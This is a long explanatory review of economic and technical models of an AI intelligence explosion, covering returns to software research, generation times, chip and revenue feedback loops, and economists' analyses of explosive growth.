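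A year of progress here means the amount that chips and software together have recently produced in a year, which is about one order of magnitude of effective compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software. Software would therefore have to improve six times as fast as it has recently to deliver three years of progress in one year without more chips, and twenty times as fast to deliver ten.

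Suppose automation makes software progress eight times as fast on the first day, and no labour is wasted on duplicated work. If r is 1, the pace stays the same and the first year brings four years of progress. If r is 0.8, the pace falls and the first year brings a little over two years of progress. If r is 1.25 and stays there, the first three years of progress take about five months, and the next seven take less than two months. A very large explosion therefore needs r to stay above 1 for a long time, which Davidson doubts would happen. He sees a good chance that r falls below 1 within ten orders of magnitude of progress, even if it starts above 1.

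All three inputs involve judgement. The estimate of the initial speed-up relies partly on guesses by five AI laboratory employees. The range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, combines data on past research with an adjustment for the quality of AI researchers. Davidson made this adjustment by converting quality into quantity. If a slightly better researcher achieves as much as three ordinary ones, the improvement counts as a tripling of the workforce, and each later improvement of the same size counts as another tripling.

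Davidson's median inputs imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes AI researchers four times as productive, but this estimate may be too high or too low. When he recalculated it from a survey of laboratory researchers, he got a factor of only 2.2 and concluded that he might have given quality too much weight. But he agreed with a reader on LessWrong that the method might undervalue AI smarter than any person, because it extrapolates from differences between ordinary people.

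### How high is the ceiling?

The distance to the ceiling is the least certain of the three inputs. Davidson and Houlden put it at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Part of that is the gap between current AI and the learning efficiency of the human brain, and the remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude lie beyond the brain. To estimate the part beyond the brain, Davidson asked various people how a machine might learn more efficiently and how large each gain could be. Better data, for example, might make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and a better basic learning algorithm 3 to 30 times.

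One reader asked why the last range stopped at 30 rather than 300 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics barely limit it. Davidson conceded that this part of the estimate was "especially ungrounded" and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range he had simulated. Another reader noticed that the highest guesses multiplied to 14 orders of magnitude, but the paper had given 12 and then lowered that to 10 as a precaution.

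Davidson then reran the model with an upper limit of 16 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. The probability of more than three years of progress in one year hardly changed, because most simulations reach that point long before the limit matters. The limit had a much larger effect on the forecasts of faster progress. The probability of more than ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, and the probability of more than fifteen years in four months rose from roughly zero to about 10%.

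Past efficiency gains are a poor guide to the ceiling. Epoch AI found that training a model as good as GPT-2 became 100 times as efficient over three years, and found no much larger gain that it was confident in. But that measures how much less computation developers need to match an old model, and there may be more room to improve what they can build with a given amount. A much larger gain has happened at least once in another technology, when the cost of transistors fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson also estimated that the brain performs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, some 6 orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic limit for ordinary computing. However, that energy limit doesn't determine how much a machine can learn from each FLOP.

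More chips would affect the speed of an explosion more than its extent. Davidson estimated that tripling a developer's compute would make progress two to three times as fast, so ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve. But he thought total progress over the full year might rise only to about eleven years' worth, because software progress slows quickly once r is below 1.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

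Ord asks what kind of curve an explosion would follow if no ceiling stopped it. In the power-law model, growth is exponential if r is exactly 1 and singular if r is even slightly higher, so it looks as though anything faster than an exponential must reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a consequence of choosing a power law. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A, which keeps rising as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the solution is

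A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

which is finite at every date. If A starts at 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 20 million after two and 10^20 after three, and it never reaches infinity.

The difference comes from how quickly the doubling times shrink. If dA/dt equals A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the endless series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to just 2. If dA/dt equals A log A, the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These also approach zero, but their sum grows past any number, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long. For growth of the general form dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to reach infinity from A₀ is

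t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular only if this total is finite.

Research output could be proportional to A log A, where A is the number of AI researchers, if each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to log A because they learn from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because he thought a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks it would be little more than a curiosity on its own, since even mild duplication or fishing-out could push growth back below it. He gives much more weight to the time it takes to build each new AI.

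### Time per generation

These equations, like Davidson's 2023 model, assume that improvements take effect immediately. Ord instead accounts for what he calls the generation time, which is the time it takes to find a better method, train a system with it and put that system to work on the next improvement.

If every generation takes the same time, singular growth is impossible, however much better each AI is than its predecessor, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. An improvement of A² per step would produce a singularity in the continuous equation, but with a fixed generation time it produces only doubly exponential growth, as A log A does in the continuous equation.

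Singular growth therefore requires generation times to shrink quickly towards zero. The table compares a case where the nth generation takes 1/n years with one where it takes 1/2^n years.

| Generations completed | Total time if each takes 1/n | Total time if each takes 1/2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | just under 1 |
| 1 million | 14.4 | just under 1 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 1 |

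The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case like the right-hand column in 1985. He imagined AIs taking over the work of doubling computer speeds, which had been taking people two years. Faster computers make the AIs think faster, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hans Moravec later found that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if speeds don't double with each one. The generation times have a finite sum if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

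By Ord's theorem, growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity. Growth can be singular even if the improvements shrink, for example when A gains only 1/n in the nth generation and generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01. If generation times shrink as 1/n, their sum is infinite, so growth is not singular even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A.

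### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades to develop, and a better pretraining method takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, in seconds, but repeated redesigns will soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same.

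If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to build, an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last, and people need a year to build one. Capability then doubles every year, which is exponential growth at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time, so growth becomes super-exponential. If a generation can't take less than a month, growth eventually becomes exponential again, this time at machine speed, with capability doubling every month. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

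Capability that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so even exponential growth can overwhelm everyone who has to respond to it. Ord says that growth doesn't have to be singular to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

An intelligence explosion could level off at any of several points. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. Silicon chips might reach their limit far below what physics allows, and neural networks far below the best possible algorithm. Some skills might be out of reach because no training data for them exists. An explosion could also stall early because of flaws in the AI that started it. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an explosion would end near perfect rationality, or that every explosion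 would end at the same level.

The standard economic model can't produce such a plateau by itself, because its diminishing returns slow progress but never stop it. Modellers have to add a ceiling, as Davidson and Houlden did.

### Would retraining block an explosion?

The clearest candidate for a minimum generation time is the time it takes to train a new model from scratch, about three months today. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

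His main argument starts from his estimate that, if new algorithms took effect immediately, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. (An r of 1.25 gives this number if λ is 1.) Retraining adds a second step, so the pace doubles only if training also takes half as long. Developers can halve training time by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model faster on the same chips. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise have doubled with every doubling of software, retraining raises the requirement from one doubling to two, a much larger delay.

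A spreadsheet model in the same note gives a bigger effect. It assumes that when AI takes over the research, software is improving about ten times as fast as today, and calculates how long software then takes to reach infinity. When retraining is included, the model splits compute evenly between research and continuous training.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run takes 30 days | Retraining, first run takes 100 days |
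|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought attributes the gap between 20% and a factor of two or three to different assumptions about the period before full automation. The simple argument assumes that developers have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. In the spreadsheet, runs still take 30 or 100 days when developers reach tenfold progress. Retraining therefore delays an explosion most if research is automated suddenly.

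Both calculations assume that training times can shrink without limit, which Ord doubts. Repeatedly halving the length of a training run requires spreading the work across chips ever more efficiently, and Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if that isn't possible.

Combining the two Forethought analyses shows roughly when this limit would matter. Cutting training from 90 days to one day takes about 6.5 halvings. If each halving comes with six doublings of software, that takes 39 doublings, or nearly 12 orders of magnitude. That is more than the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range for the ceiling, so software might well stop improving before training got that short. With only two doublings per halving, training reaches one day after about 4 orders of magnitude, below the bottom of their range. A one-day minimum would therefore have little effect on a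 gradual explosion, but it would cut off the most extreme ones early. A minimum of several weeks would affect both.

Chan and colleagues say training is one of the processes that could hold back an explosion, but that direct evidence about the size of this effect is lacking. In their example of a tenfold acceleration, the ninth doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about two weeks, far less than a training run takes now. Developers might avoid the problem by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training. Davidson also thinks that better ways of running existing models could allow a very fast explosion without any retraining, but neither of his calculations includes them.

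Ord's result changes little about the early part of a forecast, since few modellers expected literal infinity and making three years of progress in one year doesn't require a singularity. It changes the late part more, because a power law puts enormous gains in the last few weeks before it reaches infinity. Those gains should carry little weight in a forecast unless somebody can explain how the whole loop, including training, would run in days or hours. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

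He also warns that growth rates that rise for a while don't necessarily lead to a singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a power law fitted to these figures would suggest a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

### Measures that create or hide a singularity

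The shape of the curve also depends on what A measures. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad says that any such hypothesis must first specify a quantity, and he chooses the general intelligence of AI systems. But there is no agreed scale for general intelligence, and even a ranking of AI systems from least to most intelligent wouldn't show how far apart they are.

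Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, which has grown exponentially. A logarithm can also make super-exponential growth look slower, but it can't remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

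Other changes of scale can create or hide a singularity. Suppose an AI's success rate on one kind of task rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the success rate reaches 100% on some date, the number of tasks per failure becomes infinite on that date, even though the success rate has risen by only a fraction of a point and the AI has simply stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

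Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between failures. One of the curves in the AI Futures Model reaches an infinite horizon at a finite date. An AI with an infinite horizon would do computer tasks like those in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be unable to keep learning on the job or come up with original ideas, and it might need far more computation than another AI doing the same tasks.

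## What happens when chips and revenue join the feedback loop?

AI can help design chips, manufacture them and earn the money that pays for them. These feedback loops are slower than the software loop because chips take months to make and chip factories take years to build. They matter most if better software alone can't keep AI progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, because a growing stock might sustain the acceleration.

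### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the methods for running models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the chip factories and run them. Better AI, trained on the extra chips, then designs better robots.

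| Loop | Main delay | Chance it accelerates alone | Chance with the loops above it | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | – | 13 |
| Chip technology | Many months to make enough new chips | 65% | 75% | 6 more |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% | 5 more, or 14 with all of the sun's energy |

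A factory can start producing a new design within weeks, but the design makes little difference until the new chips are a large part of the stock. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated from Nvidia's revenue that it would take about a year to make as many AI chips as already existed. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as later estimates suggest, doubling the stock takes about seven months. A developer can shorten the wait by putting a larger share of the new chips into its biggest training run.

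They expect AI to take over the loops in the order shown in the table. AI laboratories can generate the data they need to automate their own work, and software research needs no physical equipment beyond chips. Chip research is more varied, depends on physical experiments and relies on knowledge that engineers outside the AI companies pass on to apprentices. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. An explosion could therefore come from software alone, from software and chip technology together (an "AI-technology" explosion), or from all three loops (a "full-stack" explosion). Each type would probably be less sudden than the one before.

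The odds rise down the table because the returns look better. For chip research, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect returns below the historical figure of about 5 if only the amount of thinking increases, and lower still as chips approach physical limits, but probably above 1. In chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so returns are 1 even without new ideas. Better robot designs would raise returns above 1, while scarce raw materials would lower them, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

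These probabilities are judgements that leave out regulation and war. The 75% for software and chip technology together is a little lower than the 83% it would be if the two chances were independent, so the essay seems to treat the two loops as likely to fail for similar reasons.

A later loop can also restart an earlier one, because new chips create opportunities to develop software suited to them. This fits evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that the most valuable algorithms of the past decade helped mainly on bigger computers.

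### When two weak loops accelerate together

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a rule for how such loops combine. They model research sectors as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. Cunningham and colleagues write the links as a matrix of elasticities, M. Each entry is the percentage by which one sector's rate of improvement rises when the level reached in another sector, or in the same one, rises by 1%.

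Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. Suppose every sector's level rises by a small percentage, in proportions that make each sector's rate of improvement rise by the same multiple of its own level's percentage increase. The dominant eigenvalue is the largest multiple for which this is possible. If it is above 1, the rates of improvement rise by a larger percentage than the levels, so percentage growth speeds up.

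Here is an invented example with two sectors:

| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of software improvement | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| Rate of chip improvement | +0.5% | +0.6% |

If only software improves, a 1% gain raises its rate of improvement by just 0.6%, so its percentage growth slows and each doubling takes 32% longer than the last. Growth also slows if only chips improve. But if both improve by 1%, each one's rate of improvement rises by 1.1% (0.6% + 0.5%). The dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, so growth accelerates and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last.

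For any two sectors with own-effects a and d, both below 1, and cross-effects b and c, the eigenvalue exceeds 1 when

b × c > (1−a) × (1−d)

In the example, 0.25 is greater than 0.16. Because the cross-effects multiply, software and chips must each help improve the other. If better chips did nothing for software research, b × c would be zero and there would be no acceleration, however much software improved chip design. A weak effect in one direction can still be enough if the other is strong. For example, cross-effects of 0.1 and 2.5 give the same eigenvalue as two of 0.5.

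Even with an eigenvalue above 1, dramatic change may be many years away. If the first doubling in the example takes a year, the doubling time falls to six months after about seven and a half years, and the curve reaches infinity after about 15 years. With cross-effects of 0.41 instead of 0.5, the eigenvalue is 1.01 and the curve reaches infinity after 145 years.

### AI labour that money can buy

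Output has always paid for more machines and buildings, which produce more output. This loop doesn't make growth explosive, because adding machines to a fixed workforce brings diminishing returns. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues first published on VoxEU, explains what changes when AI can do some of the workers' tasks. Output can then pay for chips that run "AI workers", which produce goods, do research and improve AI itself. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

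Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same loop can run inside a single company. Better models bring in more revenue, which the company spends on more chips and data to make the next models better. They think this is self-evidently happening already, and that it could accelerate capabilities without much effect on the wider economy.

Their condition for acceleration adds up the contributions of three channels. The table uses invented numbers for a company whose revenue rises by 0.4% when its models become 1% more capable.

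| Channel | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI improves algorithms directly | 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Revenue buys training compute and data | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Revenue buys chips for research | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Total | | 1.06 |

In the first row, 1% more capability makes algorithms improve 0.7% faster, and 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%. Dividing by β, also 0.5 here, converts faster research into its eventual effect on efficiency. In the second row, 1% more training compute and data raises capability by 0.6%. In the third, 1% more computation for experiments and AI researchers makes algorithms improve 0.3% faster. The contribution from algorithms alone is well below 1, but adding the contribution from money brings the total above 1.

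If the second channel were strong enough, capabilities could accelerate without any better algorithms, because revenue from each generation of AI would pay for a larger training run.

The condition assumes that purchases of chips and data rise in proportion to revenue. That is reasonable for one company, which can buy more chips without much affecting their price. It is less reasonable for the whole industry. When every company tries to buy more chips at once and chip factories are already at full capacity, some of the extra money only raises prices.

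### How much automation is enough?

To apply their rule to the whole economy, Davidson and colleagues need only labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI automates in each sector. They calculate that growth becomes explosive if AI automates 13% of tasks in every sector. This is surprisingly low, less than the 20% of cognitive tasks at which Davidson's 2023 definition of takeoff begins.

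A rough calculation shows where such a number can come from. Take returns to research of 1 for software, 5 for chips and about 0.3 for technology in the rest of the economy, and suppose that labour receives half of all income. AI does a fraction f of the tasks in every sector, and the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. Total labour then rises by f%, with these effects:

- Software improves by f%.
- FLOP per dollar improves by 5f%.
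- Output rises by f%, once the stock of machines and buildings has grown in proportion.
- Output rises by another 0.6f%, because of better technology in general.

The supply of AI labour is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by the dollars spent on chips, so gains in all three add to it. The original 1% increase leads to a further increase of 7.6f%, which is larger than the original if f is greater than 1/7.6, or about 13%.

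Chips contribute 5 of the 7.6, so automating chip research has several times the effect of automating the same share of ordinary production. The threshold also depends heavily on the historical figure of 5. If the returns to chip research were 1 instead, AI would have to automate 28% of tasks to reach it. The true returns may well lie between 1 and 5.

Automation speeds up growth substantially before it reaches the threshold, because each round of feedback sets off another. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate. In the rough calculation, the growth rate doubles at about 7% and increases roughly tenfold at 12%.

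Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Growth becomes singular within six years. In the rough calculation, software contributes 1 and the other sectors add 5% of 6.6, or 0.33, for a total of 1.33, which is above the threshold of 1. A small amount of automation elsewhere can therefore make up for a modest shortfall in software, but not a large one. If the returns to software research were 0.6, the total would be 0.93 and growth would not explode.

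### Bottlenecks and building times

The 13% threshold assumes that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. The column calls this an important simplification. According to the column, real economies have bottlenecks, so each additional AI worker would add less to output. It calls this effect "endogenous dampening" and cites a 2026 paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti.

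Dampening can be severe. Suppose AI does 20% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution is two-thirds, the value Davidson used in 2023. At first, 1% more AI labour raises total labour by 0.2%, which is above the 0.13% threshold. After AI labour has grown a hundredfold, another 1% raises total labour by only 0.02%. AI would then have to do about 45% of all tasks to get back above the threshold.

With bottlenecks, AI has to keep learning new tasks as its numbers grow, because reaching some fixed share of tasks isn't enough. Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still explode if automation spreads fast enough to offset the bottlenecks' dampening effect. Tadepalli reached a similar conclusion about AI research, but the wider economy includes a lot of physical work, where progress may be slower. The six-year simulation leaves these bottlenecks out.

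The six-year estimate is also hard to reconcile with construction times. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues use assumes that money starts adding to the stock of chips immediately, but a real order may have to wait years for a factory to be built. Ord showed that growth can't be singular unless the time for each pass through the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that AI could find quicker ways to build chip factories, but cutting construction from years to months would still leave a minimum delay. The estimate is therefore more useful for judging how soon construction times might limit growth than for dating a singularity.

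### Running out of GDP

Companies cannot keep increasing their spending on chips at the present rate for long. If OpenAI kept tripling its compute budget from the $50 billion planned for 2026, the budget would pass the world's annual output of about $100 trillion in 2033. Cunningham and colleagues list broader economic growth, capital and power among the things that could limit compute.

Once AI's share of world output stops rising, spending on chips can grow only as fast as output. If output grew by 3% a year and FLOP per dollar by 26%, the supply of new computation would grow about 1.3-fold a year, whereas total capacity now grows 3.3-fold. Most of today's growth therefore comes from AI taking a larger share of the world's resources, which can't continue indefinitely, so this growth is poor evidence that an economic loop can sustain itself. AI would have to make the whole economy grow much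 faster for that to happen.

This limit could also slow software progress, as it slowed hardware growth, if researchers need ever larger experiments or if the best new methods work only in larger training runs.

### Investors, power and politics

Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, rather than revenue, currently finances most of the laboratories' work. This can make the loop faster, because investors pay today for abilities that they expect AI to have in several years. It also makes the loop fragile, because investors could cut a laboratory's funding after a disappointing model, even if it was better than the one before, or simply because interest rates rose.

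Past budgets are a poor guide to how much money better capabilities bring in. Cunningham and colleagues found no credible estimates of how the laboratories' cost of raising money changes as their models improve.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) are more optimistic about investment. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, they argue that Epoch AI's GATE model supports spending much more on AI than companies do now, although the planner in the model's basic version has perfect foresight and real investors bear the risk of being wrong.

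A company with enough money still needs electricity and somewhere to put its chips. In the network model, power would be another input with its own rate of growth. If chips couldn't run without it and generating capacity grew slowly, extra revenue would buy less and less additional computation. Better AI might help design power stations, but building them and connecting them to the grid would still take time.

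Local opposition to data centres is harder to model. Residents who object to the noise, the water use or the effect on electricity prices may persuade a local authority to refuse permission. More revenue can pay for compensation or a site elsewhere, but it doesn't guarantee consent. Visible progress in AI might even strengthen the opposition, which would weaken the feedback loop as capabilities grew. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political and regulatory limits could substantially slow deployment even after the technical conditions for acceleration are met.

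Such limits could affect both where and when an acceleration happens. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a software explosion to begin in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. An explosion that also needed better chips would probably give some of that power to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have important parts of the chip industry. An explosion that depended on building factories quickly would be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states, which combine strong industry with more permissive regulation.

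## What do the economists' review articles conclude?

The economists who have reviewed the subject broadly agree that growth could explode if machines did all work, but they disagree about how long the last tasks that need people would limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive economic growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 30%, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries. This can happen without explosive AI progress, and vice versa. A laboratory could make its algorithms a thousand times as efficient while the economy grew by 3%, and in some models, building more AI is enough to bring economic growth to 30% even after the AI has stopped improving.

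### Automation one task at a time

The reviews share a framework from Aghion, Jones and Jones's 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. In this framework, people do each task in the economy until it is automated, and then capital (machines, buildings and computers) does it.

In an earlier model by the economist Joseph Zeira, automation speeds up growth. If α is the automated share of the work and technology improves at rate g, income per person grows at g/(1−α) in the long run, so raising α from one-third to two-thirds doubles the growth rate. But for most of the twentieth century, machines took over a great deal of work while growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly stable.

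Aghion and colleagues explain this by making tasks poor substitutes for one another:

Y = A [x(K/x)^ρ + (1−x)(L/(1−x))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here x is the share of tasks that capital does, and ρ is negative, as in Davidson's automation formula. Each automated task gets K/x units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1−x) units of labour. As capital accumulates, automated goods become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as they have with food. The work that still needs people becomes relatively expensive and takes up more of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

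Nearly everything can then be automated without growth speeding up. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and firms automate 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, output growth settles at about 2% a year. After 230 years, people do only a tenth of the tasks they started with, and growth is no faster. In the example that Aghion and colleagues plot, labour still earns about two-thirds of all income in the long run, because the few tasks left to people are indispensable.

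Growth speeds up if firms automate a rising share of the remaining tasks each year, or if they automate every task. When capital does everything, doubling capital doubles output, because a fixed workforce no longer causes diminishing returns. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the 2017 work found explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. If research still needs people for some steps, those steps can prevent explosive growth. AI could even slow growth in that case by making it easier for firms to take one another's business, which gives them less reason to pay human researchers.

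Aghion and colleagues wrote that economists didn't know enough about how automation responds to research to say which force would be stronger, so they didn't predict which of these cases would occur.

### The case from increasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu set out three arguments for explosive growth and nine against, and judge how likely each is to be decisive. Their main argument for it concerns what happens when labour becomes something that money can buy more of. Suppose output is

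Y = A K^κ

where A is technology in the whole economy and K includes the computers and robots that do people's former jobs. Growth becomes explosive if

r + κ > 1

where r is the returns to research for the economy as a whole. Erdil and Besiroglu use the estimate of 0.32 by Bloom and colleagues, so κ has to be above 0.68. If AI can replace everyone, κ should be close to 1, since a second set of identical factories with identical AI workers would double output. Doubling both capital and cumulative research effort then multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. The extra output pays for more than another doubling of both, and growth accelerates. With people still doing the work, κ is only about a third, and the same doubling raises output by just 57%.

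Because K grows too, an economic explosion doesn't need r to be above 1, as a software intelligence explosion does.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument fairly strong because the same kind of model fits economic history. It predicts that growth accelerated in the centuries when more output meant more people, and stopped accelerating when birth rates fell. They caution that the model has never been tested in an economy where labour can be manufactured.

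Their second argument needs no technological progress at all. If AI workers are cheap enough, the economy can grow explosively by reinvesting its output in more of them. By their calculation, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimated that matching the computation of a human brain would take about $15,000 of hardware at 2023 prices, which requires a saving rate of 20%, an ordinary figure for a Western country. But a brain may perform ten times as much computation as they assumed. The hardware would then cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots and the rise in chip prices that so much demand would cause.

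The third argument is that even partial automation could cause a temporary explosion. If AI does 90% of tasks in unlimited quantities, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and people and equipment move to the remaining 10%, output rises a hundredfold. If that rise took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument least, partly because AI labour wouldn't be unlimited. They estimated that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

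One objection they take seriously is that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but they think this is unlikely. They expect regulation to be imperfect, like nuclear arms control, because countries would gain so much from AI. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated both bans.

They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. AI that improves AI is only a secondary part of their argument, as one reason the cost of an AI worker might fall. They think better software could lower that cost by one or two orders of magnitude.

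### Machines that build machines

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025) organises the subject by whether AI automates production, research, or both. Automating production lets machines replicate themselves, and automating research lets them improve themselves. Trammell and Korinek find that self-replication has the more certain effect on growth, although forecasters of AI takeoff usually begin with self-improvement.

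In their simplest case, machines are perfect substitutes for people:

Y = AK + BL

A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A never changes, the stock of machines grows exponentially, and the economy soon grows with it, whatever happens to L. If A rises, growth accelerates. Labour's share of income falls to zero in both cases.

Automating research alone has a less certain effect. It may accelerate growth if many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, but limits on the research process could keep growth bounded. In their framework, an AI company that automated its own research might not transform the economy until machines could also do much of its other work.

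Trammell and Korinek expect natural resources, the usual objection to self-replicating machines, to slow growth somewhat. But they note that resources receive under 5% of income, a share that isn't clearly rising, and that humanity uses energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. In their central case, the steady growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income going to inputs that can't be increased. That share is about 67% when labour is one of those inputs and 5% when only land and other resources remain, so the growth rate rises about 13-fold. An economy growing at 2% would end up growing at about 27%, a steady exponential rate just short of Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth.

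Wages could rise or fall. They could fall if robots improve so quickly that their owners move capital out of the equipment that makes people productive and into more robots.

Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities, but they argue that full automation will probably come eventually even without a breakthrough. If a machine that can do any job is possible at some price, rising wages will one day make it worth building.

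### Jones's weak links

Charles Jones, one of the three economists behind the 2017 framework, reviewed the question again in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but expects weak links to delay most of the gains. For example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but productivity has not risen nearly as much.

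Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Perhaps no single technology can raise the growth rate, or perhaps growth would have slowed without these inventions. Under the second possibility, which Jones raised in a talk in May 2026, AI would be the next invention that keeps growth at 2%.

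Jones and Tonetti calculate how much weak links matter by imagining that AI makes some tasks free and unlimited overnight. If those tasks account for a share v of the economy's costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−v))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the economy. If σ is 0.5, an infinite amount of software would raise output by 2%. The table applies the formula to larger shares and other values of σ.

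| Elasticity of substitution | Software (2% of costs) | Cognitive labour (one-third of costs) | Half of all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | +700% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive labour makes the economy only 19% larger. Jones also gets 19% in his published essay, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor. But in the essay cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs, so this formula gives 19% only if σ is 0.2. Spread over 20 years, a 19% gain would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth.

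These examples understate the long-run gain because they leave the displaced workers idle. If people and equipment moved from the cognitive tasks to the other two-thirds, output would rise by a further 50%, for a total gain of 78% instead of 19%. Programmers can't quickly become electricians, so the smaller figure may be closer in the short run.

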